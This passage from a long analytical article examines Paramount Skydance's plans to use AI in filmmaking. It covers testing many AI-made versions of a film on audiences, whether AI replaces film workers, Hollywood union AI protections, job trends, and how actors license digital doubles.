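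Ellison's examples are all successes, which makes the risks look better than they were. Plenty of cheap science-fiction films came out in the 1980s that few people remember. Taking more risks would mean more flops, even if the policy made money overall. In its most favourable version, the imaginary film costs $28.5 million to make and needs to be a hit about one time in five. If a studio made ten such films, each with a 20% chance of success, there would be about a one-in-nine chance that all ten would fail, at a loss of nearly $500 million. Netflix or Disney could keep making films until it had a hit, but Skydance would have to explain the losses to its lenders.

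## Making a film 15 or 20 times to test it on audiences

Cheaper production would make a flop less costly, and Ellison has suggested that AI could also make flops less common. In March 2026, eight months before the earnings call, he spoke at a finance conference with Gerry Cardinale of RedBird, who is an investor in Ellison's company and sits on its board. "If you can make the movie 15 times, 20 times", Ellison said, and get audiences' reactions, "you're going to be able to tell better stories". Barmack quotes the remark from a document on the company's investor website.

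Testing many versions of a film looks worth the cost. In the earlier example of a $65 million original film, a hit returned $260 million more than a flop, so each percentage point added to the chance of a hit is worth $2.6 million. If a rough AI-made version cost $250,000 to produce and test (an invented figure), twenty would cost $5 million, and the studio would get its money back if they raised the chance of a hit by two points. But it is hard to know whether the version that wins the test is the best film.

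### How studios test films now

Studios usually test one version at a time, late in production. A research company recruits a few hundred people who resemble the intended audience and shows them a nearly complete cut, often with temporary music and unfinished effects. The viewers fill in a questionnaire, and about twenty of them stay to discuss the film. Executives focus most on the percentage who call the film "excellent" or "very good" and the percentage who would definitely recommend it.

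If a film tests poorly, the editor can shorten or rearrange scenes. For larger changes, the studio has to bring back the cast, rebuild the sets and reshoot. Paramount reshot the ending of *Fatal Attraction* in 1987. In the original ending, the spurned lover kills herself and the police arrest the married man she had pursued. Test audiences wanted to see her punished, so Paramount spent more than $1 million on a new ending in which the man's wife shoots her. Glenn Close, who played the lover, fought the change, but the film took in about $320 million worldwide. Paramount had to film the whole story before learning that audiences disliked the ending, and it could afford to try only one replacement.

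### What "making" a film could mean

Ellison didn't say how complete each of the 15 or 20 versions would be, and the cost depends almost entirely on that.

A cheap option is to edit storyboards together with recorded voices. With image models, a studio could make twenty of these storyboard versions for less than the price of one day's filming. But ordinary viewers have to imagine the acting, lighting and pace, so they may be poor at judging a film from storyboards.

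A rough AI-made cut would be a full-length film with generated pictures, synthetic voices and temporary music. Live-action studios have nothing quite like it today, since they usually make moving previews only for complicated action scenes. Unlike a test screening, the AI cut could come before the shoot, when changing the ending means rewriting some pages of the script. The most sensible reading of Ellison's remark is probably that he meant this kind of cut.

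Taken literally, though, "make the movie" means finished alternatives, any of which the studio could release. Ordinary methods would be too expensive. Even if each of 19 alternatives required reshooting only a tenth of a $65 million film, the reshoots would cost about $124 million. It becomes possible only if software generates most of what is on screen. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) covers one film made that way, Zack London's *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, which opened in a Los Angeles cinema. A director can therefore finish a feature without filming anything, but a studio selling a film on its star would still need that star's consent to twenty generated performances.

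### The luck of the highest score

Testing many versions creates a statistical problem that testing one does not. Suppose a studio makes 20 equally good versions of a film, each of which 70% of the target audience would call "excellent" or "very good". The studio shows each version to a different group of 233 people. Some groups will happen to contain more fans than others, so the versions' scores will differ by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance error in a score, is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 233, or 3 percentage points.

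Most of the scores will fall between 67 and 73, but with 20 tries a few will land further out. The highest of 20 random results is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The winner will therefore score about 75.6, which is 5.6 points above the average version, by luck alone. The worst will score about 64.4, so an executive would see a gap of about 11 points between two versions that audiences like equally.

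A second test on new viewers exposes the mistake. The winning version came first by luck, so its expected score in the new test is 70, and it has only about a 3% chance of reaching 75.6 again. Retesting it on the same people would work less well, because the group that happened to contain too many fans would still contain them.

Real versions would differ in quality. The studio's gain depends on the size of those differences relative to the error in the test. The table is based on 20 hypothetical versions whose true scores vary around 70, with the same 3-point standard error.

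| Typical spread of true scores (standard deviation) | Winner's apparent lead over the average version | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.6 points | 0 |
| 1 point | 5.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 3 points | 7.9 points | 4.0 points |
| 6 points | 12.5 points | 10.0 points |

Ellison's idea works best when the versions differ in big ways, such as having different endings or heroes, because the studio may then find a much better film. If they differ only in a few jokes and the length of a chase, chance will mostly decide which one scores best. Directors and stars, however, are most likely to resist the big changes.

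Retesting only the best four or five versions on larger groups would keep the cost down. Even so, the studio would need about 1,900 viewers per version for a true 3-point difference between two versions to be twice its standard error. People in a cinema also laugh and fidget together, so 233 viewers in one room give a studio less information than 233 watching separately.

Skydance has promised 30 films a year. If it made 20 versions of each and showed every version to a different group of 233 people, it would need about 140,000 viewers a year for the 600 versions. Skydance could reach that many people online, but some might pirate the films or spoil the endings. It would probably use the method only for its most expensive films, or for those whose makers can't agree on the story.

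Rough versions could also skew the comparison in a way that more viewers wouldn't correct. Francis Ford Coppola reportedly said that no film is as bad as its first assembly, a remark that Observations on Film Art (2008) repeats from a talk about Pixar. Even if all 20 versions are equally rough, crude pictures and synthetic voices probably do less harm to a car chase than to a scene that depends on an actor's face. Audiences could then prefer the chase for reasons that would disappear once real actors played the scene.

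### Who would choose the winner

A few powerful directors have "final cut", a contractual right to decide which version the studio releases, so they could treat audience scores for twenty versions as advice. Other directors in the Directors Guild of America normally get at least ten weeks to prepare their own cut of a feature, after which the studio can change it.

Barmack's claim that "AI-as-tastemaker" is something "every union and director will oppose" is too sweeping. In Ellison's account, AI would only produce the versions, and audiences would judge them. Some directors might welcome a cheap way to compare two endings before filming either. Fincher and Liman have already used AI heavily, though to create images rather than to choose between stories.

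Directors without final cut have good reason to object. At present, a studio that takes over a film can use only what the director shot, unless it pays to shoot more. John Ford was known for shooting so little spare footage that the studio had few other ways to edit his films. With generative AI, a studio could add scenes the director never filmed and justify them with a high test score. Contracts could prevent this by requiring the director's approval of every version, but a newcomer, the kind of filmmaker Ellison says he wants to back, would have little power to demand such a clause.

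Ellison cites *Sinners* as an example of a risk worth taking, but Coogler's deal with Warner reportedly gave him final cut, which would have kept the studio from choosing a version by audience test scores.

### Films that audiences misjudged

Test audiences are sometimes wrong. Dozens of people walked out of Warner's early screenings of Martin Scorsese's *Goodfellas*, yet it received six Oscar nominations and is now among the most admired American films. Preview audiences were confused by *Blade Runner*, another Warner release, and the 1982 version came out with an explanatory voice-over and a happier ending. It still did poorly, and in 1992 Warner released a version without either.

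These stories are famous partly because they are unusual. People rarely retell the story of a film that tested badly and deserved to. Judging test screenings fairly would require the scores and later earnings of hundreds of films, but studios keep the scores secret. *Goodfellas* is also weak evidence against comparing versions, since a low score for one cut doesn't show how a different cut would have done.

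A stronger objection is that scores favour the version the fewest people dislike. Suppose 70% of viewers rate one version very good, though hardly anyone loves it, while half of all viewers love a second version and the other half hate it. The first version scores 20 points higher. In cinemas, though, many people who would hate the second version never buy a ticket, and those who love it may come back with friends. Recruiters reduce this problem by describing the film before inviting people, and a studio can also count only the "excellent" ratings. But if Skydance chose the safest version of 30 films a year, its films might well grow more alike.

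Ellison could have given a good answer. A studio that can afford only one version of a film will usually play safe. If it can make twenty, it can include one that would otherwise seem too strange to risk. If that version scored well with test audiences, its director could use the score as evidence against a nervous executive.

### How Pixar remakes its films

Animation studios offer the best support for Ellison's idea, because they already make their films several times before release. CUNY's *Pixar Development Process* (2018) describes how Pixar's artists draw the entire story and editors join the drawings into "reels" as long as the finished film. An editor interviewed in *Incredibles 2 and an Inside Look at the Secret to Pixar's Success* (2018) said the team on the first *Incredibles* worked out action scenes and story turns in reels long before the animation started, an approach he summed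 up as "fail early".

Flaws that are invisible in a script or pitch can become obvious once people watch the story, as Pixar found with *Finding Nemo*. Its executives loved Andrew Stanton's pitch and approved the film with its story settled, hoping to avoid expensive changes during animation. But according to The Script Lab, nothing worked in the first rough reels: the flashbacks were confusing, and the father came across as smothering and hard to like. Live-action studios usually discover such problems only after the shoot, and a rough AI-made cut might let them do so sooner.

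The changes can be drastic. Pete Docter's first idea for *Monsters, Inc.* was about a man nearly thirty years old whose childhood monsters still troubled him, according to Den of Geek's *The early versions of Pixar film stories*. Stanton told Gizmodo that he later rebuilt the whole structure of *Finding Dory*.

Pixar's filmmakers, however, usually make the versions one after another, using each to fix what was wrong with the last, rather than choosing the best of twenty. They also rely heavily on one another's judgment. In 1998, the studio's own leaders decided that *Toy Story 2* fell short and sent in John Lasseter and other senior filmmakers, who rescued it in eight months (Fandom's *How Pixar Made Big Group Collaboration Work*). The new version was better largely because these filmmakers were stronger storytellers.

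Ellison could also mean making the versions in sequence, with audiences commenting on each. That would avoid much of the statistical problem, as long as the studio didn't go back and release whichever version had scored highest. But it would take longer, however fast the software is, because someone has to understand what went wrong with one version before making the next.

Making many versions does not guarantee a hit either. Inside the Magic's *Pixar Made 'Elemental' 10 Times, Hoping It Wouldn't Flop* appeared after the film's weak opening in 2023. *Elemental* eventually took in nearly $500 million worldwide, so it is a poor example of failure, but ten attempts did not prevent an alarming first weekend.

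### Whether Skydance has tried it

Skydance is not publicly known to have made 15 or 20 versions of any film for testing, although it wants to show its films to audiences earlier. A representative declined to comment for Barmack's article in October, and Ellison did not mention such a test in the November remarks that Strange quotes.

The idea may also be fairly new to him. When reporters asked in August 2025 how Paramount might use AI, he said that within about three years his daughter, a fan of *PAW Patrol*, might be able to hold a 20-minute conversation with one of its cartoon dogs (TheWrap's *New Paramount Speaks*). If Skydance begins testing films this way, outsiders may not hear of it for some time, because studios usually make test viewers sign confidentiality agreements.

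## Whether AI is a tool for artists or a replacement for them

Making a film twenty times would once have taken its artists roughly twenty times the work. With AI, it might take little more work than making it once, so artists have reason to ask what Ellison meant when he told investors that AI would "never be a replacement for them".

Judging whether AI is a tool for artists or a replacement for them requires defining both terms. AI is a tool when a person still makes the choices that shape the work, such as how a monster moves or what a character says. It is a replacement when it takes that person's place or eliminates work that someone would otherwise have been paid to do.

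The same software can be a tool for some artists and a replacement for others. Suppose ten artists at an effects company erase wires and cut actors out of their backgrounds, and new software lets three of them do the work of all ten. Those three still decide what the shot should look like, and may be glad to skip the dull part. But if the studio orders no more effects than before, the company doesn't need the other seven, and they lose their jobs.

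Extra orders could save those jobs. If the studio doubles its order, the company needs six artists, and if the order grows as fast as the artists' speed, it needs all ten. If the software only doubles an artist's speed and directors order three times as many effects, there would be work for 15.

Ellison expects productivity, or output per hour of work, to improve in every department. When it rises, a company either makes more or needs fewer hours. Skydance has already promised 30 films a year and is unlikely to go far beyond that. Unless its films become more elaborate, higher productivity will mean less work for the people who make them. Lang asked what would happen to those people, but Ellison did not answer that in his remarks.

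### An artist, an extra, a dubbing actor and a writer

Before a shoot, a storyboard artist draws each sequence shot by shot. If the director uses an image model as a tool for this work, the artist may lose a job. If the studio gives the model to the artist instead, the artist can generate rough backgrounds and spend more time on staging. So when Ellison calls AI "a tool for artists", it matters which artists he means.

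AI could also create unpaid work for storyboard artists in animation. In December 2024, members of the Animation Guild, the union for American animation workers, voted on a new contract. Matt Braly, who created the Disney series *Amphibia*, warned that a studio could give a storyboard artist a script written by AI. Storyboard artists earn nothing extra for fixing dialogue, so "we could be asked to fix an AI script in boards" for free, he said, according to Cartoon Brew. In his example, the artist keeps the job and the creative choices but also does work that a writer would have been paid to do.

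Crowd extras make few creative choices, so AI matters to them mainly through its effect on their pay. Studios have filled stadiums with digital people since the 1990s, and generative AI makes this cheaper. Suppose a scene would have used 300 extras for three days, and the studio now hires 100 and generates the rest. The extras would lose two thirds of the work on that scene, or 600 days, worth $138,000 at about $230 a day (roughly the union minimum). On a $65 million film, the studio would save only about 0.2% of the budget, too little to change anyone's mind about making an original film.

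When a studio uses AI to dub an American star into German, the German actor who would have recorded the part loses the work. In Germany one actor often voices the same star for decades, so the loss could end a career. A studio might also use AI to dub films into smaller languages that now get only subtitles, where it would not replace anyone.

For screenwriters, the main issue is pay when a studio asks them to revise a draft produced by a language model. The writer still makes choices, but starts from a plot that no person chose. A rewrite normally costs a studio much less than a new screenplay. Even a "page-one" rewrite, which replaces nearly everything, has a minimum fee of $57,500 on a high-budget film under the writers' 2026 contract, while the minimum for a full original screenplay is over $100,000. Without a rule against it, a studio could generate bad drafts just to pay the lower fee.

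The Writers Guild of America (WGA) contract has included such a rule since 2023. A company that gives someone an AI-generated screenplay to revise must treat that person as its first writer, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*. Because their contracts differ, the same AI script would earn a film writer a full fee and an animation storyboard artist nothing.

However, films often pass through several writers, and the rule doesn't require a studio that is happy with the first writer's revision to hire a second.

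### What the unions won in 2023 and 2026

Hollywood's unions negotiate with an alliance that represents the studios. Writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. In 2026 they and the directors reached new four-year agreements without striking. The alliance signed the writers' agreement on behalf of many companies listed in WGA (2026), including Paramount Pictures, New Line, HBO Films and CBS Studios, so the agreement covers much of Skydance.

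Members of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, approved their contract with 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reports. The table combines the WGA's account of its own terms with the terms in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Subject | 2023 terms | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in writing | AI does not count as a writer, and no company can require a writer to use it | Nothing |
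| Disclosure to writers | A company must tell a writer if material it hands over includes AI-generated text | Nothing |
| Selling scripts or performances to train AI | No duty to report a licence to the union | Written notice to the union, and talks if the union asks for them |
| Synthetic performers | The studio must notify the union and bargain | The studio must also show that the character adds significant value, or risk damages |
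| Dubbing with a copy of an actor's voice | The actor's consent is not necessary | The actor must consent, on films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Digital doubles | Consent and payment | The same protections when a studio makes the double without scanning the actor |

The writers gained little on AI in 2026. Their new clause applies when a company sells a licence to an unaffiliated AI developer for a public system. It doesn't require Skydance to notify the guild if it trains a private model on Warner's scripts, though the guild reserves the right to argue that its contract or the law forbids such training. Even when the clause applies, the guild is entitled only to discuss payment, not to receive it.

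The actors got more, though less than they wanted. Their negotiators were expected to ask that a studio using a synthetic performer pay into a union fund what a human would have earned in the part. People called this the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-made actress Tilly Norwood. Studio sources said the idea was a nonstarter because the studios' use of such characters was still hypothetical, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

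The studios agreed not to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. Neither side defined the phrase. The main question for a company in debt is whether a lower cost counts as value. The words "to the motion picture" suggest that the value must be something viewers would notice, but an arbitrator could disagree.

The studio must also show that the synthetic performer would do something that a digital double of a real actor couldn't. That is hard to show because, according to Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". He expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and thinks that the "uncertainty is itself a deterrent". It probably will deter the first studio to try, but later studios will face less uncertainty because they will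 know how much the first one had to pay.

These rules are harder to apply to crowds. The contract covers a synthetic character in a "role" that would otherwise go to a human. A generated waiter who takes an order clearly fills a role, but a blurred face in a stadium crowd may not.

The dubbing clause also gives no veto to the German dubbing actor, who is most likely to lose work but isn't covered by the American contract. It lets the American star refuse AI dubbing, but a star may well enjoy sounding like themselves abroad. The old rule will still apply to films that begin shooting before July 2027, including some that Skydance releases in 2028.

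Directors have the clearest job protection. Since 2023 their contract has required companies to assign directors' duties to a person and to consult the director before using generative AI in creative elements, Screen Daily reports. The 2026 agreement adds the principle that "footage is footage". In television, the director of an episode directs its images whether a camera or a computer makes them, according to the Directors Guild of America (DGA) in *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026). The guild describes the change more broadly as giving directors control over AI-generated footage (DGA, 2026). That should make it harder for a studio to generate new scenes without the director's knowledge after a disappointing test screening. Employers will also pay for a programme to teach directors new skills, which suggests that both sides expect directors to use AI.

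The International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE), which represents camera operators, editors, costume makers and many other crew members, has an older contract with looser rules on AI. Its *2024-2027 IA Basic Agreement* recognizes the studios' right to use AI and their duty to negotiate over its effects on workers if the union asks. Studios can also test an AI system with a working crew for a limited time without triggering the contract's rules on technological change.

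Crew members did win some protections. No employee has to write AI prompts in a way that would displace a colleague covered by the contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What's in the new IATSE deal?* (2024). Bleeding Cool adds that employers must cover workers' legal liability for using AI, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Animation workers can ask a production to consider tools without generative AI, but they can't refuse to use it, according to *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms*.

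### What Ellison could order tomorrow

For a typical American production under these contracts, Skydance's freedom to use AI varies widely from task to task.

| What Skydance needs | Uses |
|---|---|
| No one's agreement | Summarising submitted scripts; drafting schedules and budgets; short trials of AI with a crew; dubbing with a copy of an actor's voice, if the film starts shooting before July 2027 |
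| To notify or consult someone | Generated shots and backgrounds (the director); giving a writer an AI draft (the writer); selling scripts to train an outside AI system (the guild); generative AI in animation (the Animation Guild) |
| Consent or bargaining | Digital doubles; synthetic performers; AI dubbing on later films |
| It cannot order these at all | Making a writer use AI; making crew members write prompts that displace a colleague; giving the director's job to software |

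Consultation lets a director argue against AI-generated backgrounds, but the studio can still use them unless the director's own contract includes a veto.

Effects artists are the most exposed to replacement. In the earlier example of a $65 million film, effects accounted for more than half of the savings. Studios buy most of their effects from outside companies, many of them abroad, and most effects artists have no union contract. A Skydance executive could ask those companies to bid 30% less next year, and the companies would then have to decide how many people to lay off.

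The studio also has reasons to limit its use of AI that don't come from union contracts. In 2026 the American film academy excluded synthetic performers and AI-written screenplays from its awards, according to Фильм Про. A company proud of *Sinners* would not want its next contender to be ineligible.

### What has happened to film jobs

Film workers in Los Angeles have lost a lot of work since 2022, but much of it disappeared before AI could have been the cause. FilmLA, the office that handles filming permits there, counts "shoot days", each a permission for one crew to film on location during a 24-hour period. It counted 36,792 in 2022 and 24,873 in 2023, when the strikes shut down most scripted production. The total fell to 23,480 in 2024 and 19,694 in 2025. About 70% of the decline from 2022 to 2025 came in 2023, when video models could produce only a few seconds of warped, flickering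 footage.

AI may have contributed to the 16% fall in 2025, since studios were using the tools by then. But studios had also been ordering fewer series after years of overspending on streaming, and filming more of them where governments offered larger subsidies. Spending on film and expensive television in Britain rose by 31% in 2024, to £5.6 billion, while Los Angeles had one of its worst years on record.

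Shoot days are also a poor measure of AI's effect, because FilmLA doesn't count filming on studio stages. Liman's *Bitcoin*, shot in a gray box with generated locations, would hardly add to the total, however many people it employed.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 142,000 jobs in Los Angeles County's film industry at the end of 2022 and about 100,000 two years later, a fall of 30%. These payroll figures don't distinguish jobs that moved to London from jobs lost to software.

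Television writers had some of the strongest protection against AI, but the WGA counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than the year before. Their contract couldn't prevent job losses caused by fewer series being ordered. In its summary of the 2026 agreement, the WGA attributes the losses to the industry's contraction and doesn't mention AI as a cause.

Effects companies were in trouble for similar reasons. Technicolor, which owned the effects company MPC and employed thousands of artists worldwide, collapsed in February 2025. Its management blamed the after-effects of the pandemic, the cost of reorganising the business and a drop in orders after the writers' strike. Mergers also eliminate jobs, including at Skydance, because a combined company doesn't need duplicate departments, such as two legal departments.

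The best-known estimate of AI's own effect on jobs comes from a survey of 300 entertainment executives that the consultancy CVL Economics published in January 2024. The Animation Guild and other artists' groups commissioned it. Three quarters of the executives said that generative AI had already helped their division cut, reduce or merge jobs, and CVL estimated that it would affect about 204,000 entertainment jobs over the next three years. Executives may know their own plans best, but they also like to appear up to date, and merged jobs are not always lost. The three years are almost over, and anyone checking the forecast would have to separate AI's effect from everything else that happened to the industry.

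A more direct test would compare the hours of work on similar films made with and without AI. *Bitcoin* shows how hard that is. Its 55 AI artists worked for 30 weeks, or about 32 years of full-time work in total. Kavanaugh says that AI cut the costs outside the main creative talent by $95 million. If a third of that would have gone on wages, at $100,000 a year per worker, AI removed about 317 years of work, ten times the amount the AI artists did. Фильм Про puts Kavanaugh's AI team at 150 people, but even if all of them had worked for the full 30 weeks, their work would have totaled about 87 years.

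That calculation assumes that someone would otherwise have made the film for $200 million, which is doubtful. Jed Weintrob, whose company 30 Ninjas worked on it, told *Variety* that the film's world would have been nearly impossible to finance without AI. *Bitcoin* created hundreds of jobs if the alternative was no film, but it may have employed about as many people as an ordinary $70 million thriller with fewer locations, though with different skills. A set builder who lost work on the film would have had little chance of becoming one of its 55 AI artists.

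### Soderbergh's case and the animators' case

Steven Soderbergh, who directed *Traffic* and *Ocean's Eleven*, makes a good case for AI as a tool. He used nine minutes and 40 seconds of generated images in a documentary about John Lennon. He judges a tool by whether it improves the film, and he thinks these images did. Фильм Про reports his view that many critics condemn the technology without finding out what it can do. He suspects that people would have reacted quite differently if he had made the same footage with ordinary effects, for $2.5 million and over two years.

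Soderbergh's argument is hard to fault as a claim about art, because he chose the images, judged them and put his name to them. His comparison also shows why other artists worry, since most of that $2.5 million would have gone to effects workers. They lost nothing if he would never have spent it on a documentary. But a studio that makes effects-heavy films every year would have spent the money, so using AI instead would cut effects workers' pay.

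Michael Rianda, who directed *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, helped to negotiate the Animation Guild's AI terms but then opposed the contract, because he thought its protections "could lead to the loss of a lot of jobs". He also criticised it for setting no minimum crew sizes, except for writers. Kelly Lynne D'Angelo, who served on the guild's AI committee, called the vote "a battle for our lives and livelihoods". The contract passed with 76.1% in favour.

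The guild's leaders dismissed the opponents as a small minority, though the Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns* (2024) names three members of the negotiating committee among the opponents. But the leaders conceded that "union contracts alone cannot solve this challenge", and they also wanted regulation and tax incentives for human-made work.

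Artists also object to how developers built the tools. John Rogers, who co-chairs the WGA's AI committee, told Written By, the guild's magazine, "We refuse to allow AI to steal our work." A model that learned from storyboards without permission could leave the people who drew them without work. Soderbergh's test of whether the film improves doesn't address this complaint about payment and consent.

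Ellison is mostly right so far about the first half of the definition. People still make the important choices on the films that studios have made with AI, and the directors' contract requires this. But "never" is too strong in the second half, because a studio that generates its storyboards or two thirds of a crowd has replaced someone's paid work, even if the director thinks of the software as a tool.

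Rianda's minimum crew sizes would address that second half, because a studio would have to keep hiring people no matter how fast the software became. The crew's and animators' contracts expire in 2027, so the unions can soon ask for these minimums again. Skydance would have a reason to refuse, since every position it had to keep would reduce the savings that Ellison hopes will pay for original films.

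## Film stars who license digital doubles

Extras and storyboard artists can lose paid work when a studio uses AI, but a film star can also sell the studio permission to use a digital double. No star or studio has publicly announced such a deal with Skydance, although some accounts of Ellison's remarks on 9 November 2026 present these deals as part of his announcement. Strange's long extracts from the earnings call mention no actor's likeness, and neither does InternetUA's *Гендиректор Paramount Skydance* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of The Verge's report on the call.

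The confusion may have started with Sylvester Stallone, who said on a podcast in October that "people are now selling their images". He didn't name a buyer, and he was not talking about Skydance.

### The deals and their dates

The film stars' deals closest in time to Ellison's remarks came a year earlier. On 11 November 2025, ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices, announced agreements with Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey that covered only their voices. Caine's agreement lets other companies apply to use a copy of his voice. McConaughey, an investor in ElevenLabs, wanted a Spanish audio version of his newsletter.

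In autumn 2026 the Australian international footballer Cristian Volpato made a broader deal, licensing his "digital twin" through Callandor, a Los Angeles company, according to *AI Twin Laws Reshape Athlete Likeness Rights* (Blake, 2026). Callandor keeps a register of what its clients have allowed, and brands then make the campaigns. Blake gives two dates for the deal, 14 September and 24 October, both before Ellison's call.

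David Fincher's *Cliff Booth* used doubles of its lead actors, but the terms are not public. After the call, in mid-November, British actors won new contract terms on doubles, and late that month the streaming service Lionsgate Play gave a synthetic performer the lead in a series. Skydance had no reported part in any of this.

Ellison was a producer of two films that used digital doubles. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), a digital copy of the young Arnold Schwarzenegger fights the real actor. In *Gemini Man* (2019), Will Smith plays an assassin hunted by his 23-year-old clone. Smith acted both parts, and effects artists built the clone's head and body from scratch. *Gemini Man* cost about $138 million and took in about $173 million, of which cinemas kept roughly half.

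### What counts as a digital double

News reports use "digital double", "replica", "avatar" and "AI actor" loosely, although the differences decide whose permission a studio needs.

| Type | What the software does | Example | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full digital double | Makes a real actor appear to do something they never did on camera | The beach walk in *Cliff Booth* | The actor |
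| Voice clone | Copies only the voice | A copy of the late Alain Dorval, who dubbed Stallone into French | The speaker or the heirs |
| Digital de-aging | Changes how old an actor looks in a performance they really gave | Robert De Niro in *The Irishman* | The actor, usually when signing up for the part |
| Scan of an extra | Copies a face and body for use in crowds | A stadium full of spectators | The extra, who has little bargaining power |
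| Synthetic performer | Invents a person | Tilly Norwood | No identifiable person |

One film can combine several of these uses. Strange reports that Fincher also used his actors' scans to make them younger in flashbacks, and used AI to add dialogue and adjust their mouths to match.

Extras can be scanned as accurately as stars, but they have much less bargaining power. During the 2023 strike, SAG-AFTRA said that studios wanted to scan extras for one day's pay and use the copies forever, which the studios denied.

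The London studio Particle6 created the synthetic performer Tilly Norwood and has cast her as the lead in *Misaligned*, a comedy-drama about an AI being with no childhood. According to *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy* (Pierrepont, 2026), SAG-AFTRA objects that developers trained the character on professional actors' work without permission or payment. If so, the character may draw a little from each of thousands of actors, none of whom could license it the way a star can license a digital double.

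A studio can also own a synthetic performer. Lionsgate Play presented its invented actor, Yug R.Ai, as the first of a pool that could appear in many of its programmes, according to Фильм Про's *Lionsgate Play взяла ИИ-актёра на главную роль в сериале*. His first series, about an archer from the Indian epic *Mahabharata*, has eight episodes and is due in 2027. The service that will carry it costs about $8 a year in India, which leaves little money for stars. However, Yug R.Ai starts with no fans, and studios hire stars like Brad Pitt mostly for their fans.

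### How a studio makes and uses a double

1. **Scanning.** The actor stands inside a cage of dozens of cameras, which all take a picture at the same instant. Software finds the same freckle in several pictures and, because it knows where each camera was, calculates the freckle's position in space. Millions of such points form a three-dimensional surface. This technique is called photogrammetry, and Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Actors?* describes it alongside the motion capture that often accompanies it.
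2. **Recording movement and voice.** The actor pulls dozens of faces, walks, turns and reads lines aloud. For the beach scene in *Cliff Booth*, Fincher's team recorded how each actor walked.
3. **Building the model.** Effects artists turn the surface into a CGI character that they can move. Alternatively, engineers train a generative model on pictures of the actor until it can produce the same face from new angles.
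4. **Storage.** A studio, an effects company or the actor's own agent keeps the files. Creative Artists Agency, which represents many film stars, has run a digital vault for its clients' scans since 2023.
5. **Licensing.** The actor or agent agrees with the studio what the double may do.
6. **Performance.** The actor, a stand-in or an animator controls the double's movements, or a generative model produces them from a written description.
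7. **Checking.** Artists fit the double into the shot, and the actor approves the result if the contract gives them that right.

A studio with enough old footage of an actor can build a rough digital double without a scan. Warner and Paramount own a century of films, so Skydance could probably do this for almost any famous actor. Keeping scans in an agent's vault therefore protects a star less than it seems to, but the star can still control the legal right to use the double.

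The sixth step matters most to the argument about acting. Fincher says his software has "no sliders that allow me to change performance" and that an actor's behaviour is "sacred". Recording the actors' own walks fits that principle, but generating a walk from a written description would not, even if the face looked identical.

### What a licence has to settle

| Clause | What a star would want | What a studio would want |
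|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Named scenes in one film | Sequels, games and advertisements too |
| Length | Until the film is finished | For as long as the studio owns the film |
| Approval | A veto over every shot | Approval of the script, once |
| Payment | A fee for each use | One fee in advance |
| After death | The heirs decide | The same terms continue |
| Training | No other models, and deletion of the scans | Use in the studio's own models |

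Permitted uses are especially complicated in a franchise, because the studio owns the character and the actor controls the face. Paramount was once involved in a lawsuit over this, after it licensed the characters of its sitcom *Cheers* to a company that put talking robots of two of the regulars in airport bars. The actors, George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, sued. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the case proceed, holding that they had not given up control over their own likenesses by playing the characters. The parties later settled. By the same reasoning, Skydance can put Superman in any film it likes but needs David Corenswet's agreement to show him with Corenswet's face.

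A licence could also cover private tests. If Skydance wanted to try twenty versions of a film on audiences, a star might let it use a digital double in all of them, provided that it hired the star for the version it chose and deleted the other nineteen.

A veto over every shot works for a film, which has a fixed number of shots, but not for a game. Before he died in 2024, James Earl Jones allowed Lucasfilm to recreate his Darth Vader voice with AI. In May 2025, with his family's approval, the video game *Fortnite* let players talk with Vader, and some soon got him to swear. Nobody can approve in advance every sentence such a character might produce, so the contract has to ban subjects and words instead. SAG-AFTRA also filed a complaint against the game's makers for replacing voice actors' work without bargaining. Libnanews' *Répliques numériques à Hollywood* (2026) uses Vader as an example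 of the limits of permission, and the family's consent did not settle the union's complaint.

The training clause is the hardest to enforce. A studio can delete a model built to imitate one actor, but if it has trained a general video model on the actor's scans along with millions of other pictures, it can't easily remove what the model learned from them. Deleting the original files doesn't change the model. A careful lawyer would therefore try to ban such training rather than rely on a promise to delete the scans later.

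### A worked fee

No film star's terms for a digital double are public, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a star earns $10 million for a 50-day shoot, or $200,000 a day. The studio wants to use her double in scenes that would take her ten days to film. Apart from her pay, each day of filming costs $150,000, and the effects work for the double costs $500,000.

Filming the scenes with her would cost 10 × ($200,000 + $150,000), or $3.5 million. With the double, the studio pays $500,000 plus her licence fee, so it saves money if that fee is below $3 million. She needs $2 million to earn as much as before if she can't find other work for the ten days, but any fee is extra income if she can fill them at her usual rate. The two sides would probably settle below $3 million, with a lower fee for a busier star.

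Now suppose that she receives her full $2 million for the ten days without working them. The studio spends $2.5 million instead of $3.5 million, and the whole saving comes from the crew, who lose ten days' work. That $1 million is about 1.5% of the $65 million budget in the earlier examples. The studio would save the same amount with an actor paid about $1,300 a day, roughly the union minimum, because the double doesn't change the actor's pay.

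When the actors' union made its 2023 deal, GZERO Media wondered whether having to pay for doubles would put studios off using them. On these numbers it wouldn't, as long as the double makes the shooting days unnecessary. But Fincher still filmed the beach for *Cliff Booth*, so he probably saved little of the cost of a day's filming.

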